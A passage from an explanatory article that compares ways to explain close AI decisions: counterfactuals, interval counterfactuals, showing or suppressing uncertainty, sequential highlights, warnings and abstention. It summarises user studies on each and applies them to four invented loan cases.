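A list of evidence and counter-evidence leaves users to work out how close a decision was and how much to rely on it. A system could instead show them what change would reverse the decision, how uncertain each contribution is, or what kinds of input the model handles badly, or it could give no advice. Researchers have tested all of these options, though not always on close decisions.

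### What would tip the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Suppose case D is a loan that a lender narrowly approved, with a score of 0.10 and a threshold of 0. The applicant's income contributed +2.0 and the size of the loan, 29,000, contributed −1.9. If each additional thousand lowers the score by 0.1, the decision tips at 30,000, and the explanation could be:

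> If the loan had been 30,100 instead of 29,000, the model would have refused it.

This is a point counterfactual, because it gives a single value. The usual methods look for the smallest change that crosses the threshold, so the value they find lies just beyond it. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* that this makes the advice fragile. In their example, a refused applicant learns that a salary of $50,000 would have led to approval. If the applicant then gets a raise to $49,900, they might be refused again.

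They propose interval counterfactuals, such as "anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200". Their method looks for the nearest input *x* that meets this condition:

score(*x* + *s*) ≥ threshold, for every deviation *s* no larger than *ρ*

Here *x* is the middle of the interval and *ρ* is half its width. The method first finds the nearest *x* that works for the deviations considered so far. It then searches for a deviation that would undo the change of decision, adds it to the list, and repeats both steps until it can't find another. With several factors, the method gives an interval for each, and any combination of values inside the intervals changes the decision.

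For case D, with a half-width of 2,000, the explanation would give a loan range of 30,100 to 34,100. The upper limit comes from the chosen width, and the model would also refuse a loan of 40,000. Readers could easily think that the limit comes from the model.

Both kinds of counterfactual show how close a decision was but not how divided the evidence was. Case C has the same score as D, 0.10, so if it came from the same lender, a slightly larger loan would reverse that decision too. The two applicants would get nearly the same explanation, although only D had strong evidence on both sides. D's explanation also leaves out income, even though a small fall in income would have reversed the decision as well.

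The nearest change may not be the one users prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 online workers in which people's preferred counterfactual matched the nearest one in only 64% of cases. The nearest change also depends on the model. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing only the final part of a classifier changed its counterfactuals while leaving its accuracy almost the same. The same applicant could therefore get different explanations from two models that are about equally accurate.

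Tests of point counterfactuals have had mixed results. In *Features of Explainability*, people predicted a system's decisions slightly better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and they preferred the counterfactuals. But *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an earlier study in which counterfactuals did not improve people's predictions, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong.

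### Did interval counterfactuals lead to appropriate reliance?

*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, an experiment published in April 2026, compared point and interval counterfactuals directly. Its 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. One group got no explanations, and the others got SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation before estimating the price. For the next 20, they estimated both the price and the model's prediction from the house's features alone. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or use the model's estimate, knowing that smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a gift card.

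Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. Its price estimates were more accurate for the first 20 houses, and it chose the model more often for the last 30. The gain in reliance disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden. No group was significantly better at predicting what the model would say, so people don't seem to have learned how the model worked from the intervals.

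The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, although the researchers conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior to the other types. For the price estimates, point counterfactuals came fairly close to a significant improvement over no explanation (p = .079). The results are therefore weak evidence that a lender should replace point counterfactuals with intervals.

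It is also unclear whether the additional reliance was appropriate. People tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves than when they left the estimate to the model, so choosing the model more often was probably sensible on average. But appropriate reliance also means choosing it less often for houses whose prices it gets badly wrong, which the study did not test. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted.

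The study provides little evidence about close decisions. The model predicted a price instead of choosing a class, so there was no decision threshold. Every counterfactual described what would lower the predicted price by 50,000, so all the houses were equally close to their target prices.

### Showing or suppressing uncertainty

Measurement error can make a factor's contribution uncertain. If D's income figure could be off by 10%, its contribution is +2.0 ± 0.2. The score is then 0.10 ± 0.2, so the correct decision could be either approval or refusal. A 10% error in case A's largest factor would change A's score of 1.2 by only 0.12.

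Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested two ways of handling measurement error in a system's inputs. The "show" display adds a range to each contribution. The system calculates this range by generating many hypothetical inputs within the measurement error and working out the contributions for each. The researchers first drew the ranges as curves, but many people in a pilot test could not read them, so the final version used ± numbers.

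The "suppress" display makes the explanation depend less on uncertain factors. It adds a penalty to LIME's usual fitting procedure:

penalty = λ × [(σ₁w₁)² + (σ₂w₂)² + …]

Each *w* is a factor's coefficient, each σ is the uncertainty in that factor's measurement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Uncertain factors get smaller coefficients, and the other coefficients adjust to keep the total close to the model's output.

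The paper gives an example of a wine whose alcohol and vinegar taint readings are uncertain. We can calculate a conflict score for both versions of the explanation:

| | Alcohol | Vinegar taint | pH | Sulphates | Sulphur dioxide | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 0.58 |
| Suppressed | +1.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +1.4 | 0.38 |

Suppression made the evidence look less divided, although the model and the wine were the same. If income's contribution in case D were halved to +1.0, the loan size's contribution would have to change to −0.9 to keep the total at 0.10. With stronger suppression, D would begin to look like C.

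In the main experiment, 131 people decided whether to accept or reject wines, using a system that scored each wine from 0 to 100. The threshold was 50, and the wines' scores were on average about two points from it. Each person judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system.

Showing the uncertainty made people take longer, 18.3 seconds per wine compared with 15.3 for ordinary contributions. It did not significantly change their trust, confidence or number of correct decisions. With suppressed contributions, people took no longer than usual and gave scores closer to the system's. They got 13.9 of 15 decisions right, compared with 12.6 for ordinary contributions, though the paper calls this difference significant in one place but not in another. Average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

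These results seem to favor suppression, but the researchers chose only wines that the system had predicted correctly. Anyone who copied the system was always right, so the experiment could not show whether people trusted it too much. If the system had been wrong about some wines, staying closer to its scores would probably have led to more mistakes.

The reason for the higher trust is also a problem, because Wang and colleagues suppressed the uncertain factors only in the explanation. The model still used the alcohol reading as much as before, so an error in that reading could still have changed the decision. Participants could see the original contributions by moving the mouse over the display, but a bank that showed only the suppressed version would give its staff false reassurance.

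Interviews with 12 other people show how differently users can read a range. One participant thought vinegar taint's contribution of −0.1 ± 1.0 should be positive, and used the range to justify treating it as positive. Another became more confident about rejecting a wine because the contribution of alcohol was so uncertain. The same participant also tried to make sense of the total by subtracting the number of negative bars from the number of positive ones, which would make case B a tie.

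### One factor at a time, or a warning

A system can also keep the full list but change how users go through it. In a Leiden University master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked 70 people to judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake. They answered once on their own and again after seeing one of five displays. One display had no AI advice, and another showed only the model's prediction and its score. A third added SHAP highlights, which coloured the words that pointed towards "true" or "fake".

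The fourth display revealed up to 24 highlights, three at a time, starting with the strongest. People who read to the end see them all, but the order could matter. If case B's factors appeared one at a time, people who stopped after the first would see no counter-evidence.

The fifth display added what Yao calls a boundary cue, where "boundary" refers to the limits of the model's abilities rather than the decision threshold. The cue read "This model may fail on satire, ambiguous framing, or unfamiliar events" and included an instruction to treat the model as one input among others. The text was the same for every item, so users could not tell from it whether a particular decision was close.

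The model was wrong about ten of the 25 items. The middle column below is worked out from the counts in the thesis.

| | Final answer matched wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice after first disagreeing | Final answer matched right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.7% | about 45% | 91.4% |
| All highlights at once | 61.4% | 46% | 91.0% |
| Highlights in sequence | 58.6% | about 35% | 94.3% |
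| Sequence and warning | 52.1% | about 37% | 87.6% |

Ordinary SHAP highlights did not protect people from wrong advice. With the highlights, 61.4% of answers matched the wrong advice, compared with 60.7% with the prediction alone. The warning probably helped less than the first column suggests, because people who saw it were already less likely to give answers that matched the wrong advice before seeing that advice. Among those who initially disagreed with the advice, the warning made hardly any difference to how many switched.

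Revealing the highlights in sequence looks more promising, but none of the planned comparisons between displays was statistically significant, and each percentage for wrong advice comes from at most 140 answers. People spent a median of 7.8 seconds on the sequential display and 4.0 on the ordinary one, so any benefit could come from slowing them down. Yao treats the results as exploratory and suggests comparing the sequential display with an ordinary one with an equally long delay.

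The thesis did not test a warning that appears only for close decisions, which would be a different intervention. If a general warning makes users more sceptical of everything, they will reject some correct advice. The last column shows a difference in this direction, but it was not significant either.

### Giving no advice

The simplest option for a close decision is to abstain and leave the decision to the user, who then gets neither a prediction nor the reasons for it. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 108 people, using phrases from the laptop-and-jacket study. Everyone saw correct suggestions for 20 clear phrases. For 10 ambiguous phrases, one group saw correct suggestions, one saw wrong suggestions, and one saw a message that the system could not decide.

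People labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the system suggested the right label, 69% when it abstained, and 42% when it suggested a wrong one. About half of those who saw suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them. Abstaining did not significantly affect how people judged the system's performance, competence or trustworthiness.

Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by 27 points, while correct ones raised it by only seven. At these rates, abstaining makes people more accurate if more than 7 / 34 = 21% of the suggestions would be wrong. For cases with a probability of 52.5%, people would answer about 60% correctly with suggestions and 69% if the system abstained. The 21% threshold is very rough because the seven-point difference was not significant. Like the hard sentences in the earlier study, the ambiguous phrases resembled case C more than case D.

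*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less reason for a model to abstain. On 122 questions for which a model had low confidence, seeing its top two answers made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help. These people would have been less accurate overall if the model had abstained. Perhaps a choice of two answers is less misleading than a single suggestion, although participants still adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

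Abstaining can also affect decisions in its own right. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. A model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and a patient could have several of these at once. For one group, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the diagnoses concerned:

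| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed significantly more necessary treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this, or the diagnoses the model did show may have drawn their attention. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and two points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance.

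When an AI abstains from some decisions, the effect on whether people accept its later advice may depend on how expert they feel. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from October 2026 in which 455 people received AI advice on eight financial decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI abstained on two of the earlier decisions. Among those who rated their own financial skills highest, this raised acceptance of advice on the last two decisions from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though this fall was not significant by itself.

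The self-rated experts also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, which may be why they were more open to its advice. But the AI abstained at random, although participants had been told it would give advice when this was likely to help, and all its advice was sound. The experiment therefore shows how people react when an AI sometimes withholds advice, but it doesn't show whether withholding advice on close decisions improves them.

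### Which option suits which case?

The four invented cases show what each option can distinguish. In the second row, each contribution is assumed to have an independent error of about 10% of its size.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score that would tip the decision | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with its uncertainty | 1.2 ± 0.12 | 1.2 ± 0.31 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.28 |
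| First factor in a sequence | +1.2 | +2.4 | +0.06 | +2.0 |
| Chance that the advice is wrong | 23% | 23% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

None of these options is necessary in Case A, because its one strong factor explains the decision. A counterfactual could still help a refused applicant.

In case B, a counterfactual would show that the decision is not close despite the strong factors against it. Revealing the factors one at a time might help users take in the counter-evidence, as long as they read past the first one. Abstaining makes little sense here because the 23% chance of error is about the same as the break-even point, which is very roughly 21%.

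Case C is the best candidate for abstaining because the model has almost no information about it, and a counterfactual would make a trivial change look important. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that a medical system could recommend further tests instead of offering an uncertain diagnosis. Similarly, a lender could ask for more information.

Abstaining is also defensible in case D if the user can do better than 52.5% alone, but it would hide two strong factors that the user might be able to check. Showing the uncertainty seems more useful, because a loan officer would learn that an ordinary error in the income figure could reverse the decision. A point counterfactual would give a similar warning in one sentence. Suppressing the uncertain factor would be the worst choice, because it would make the explanation look more certain without making the decision any safer.
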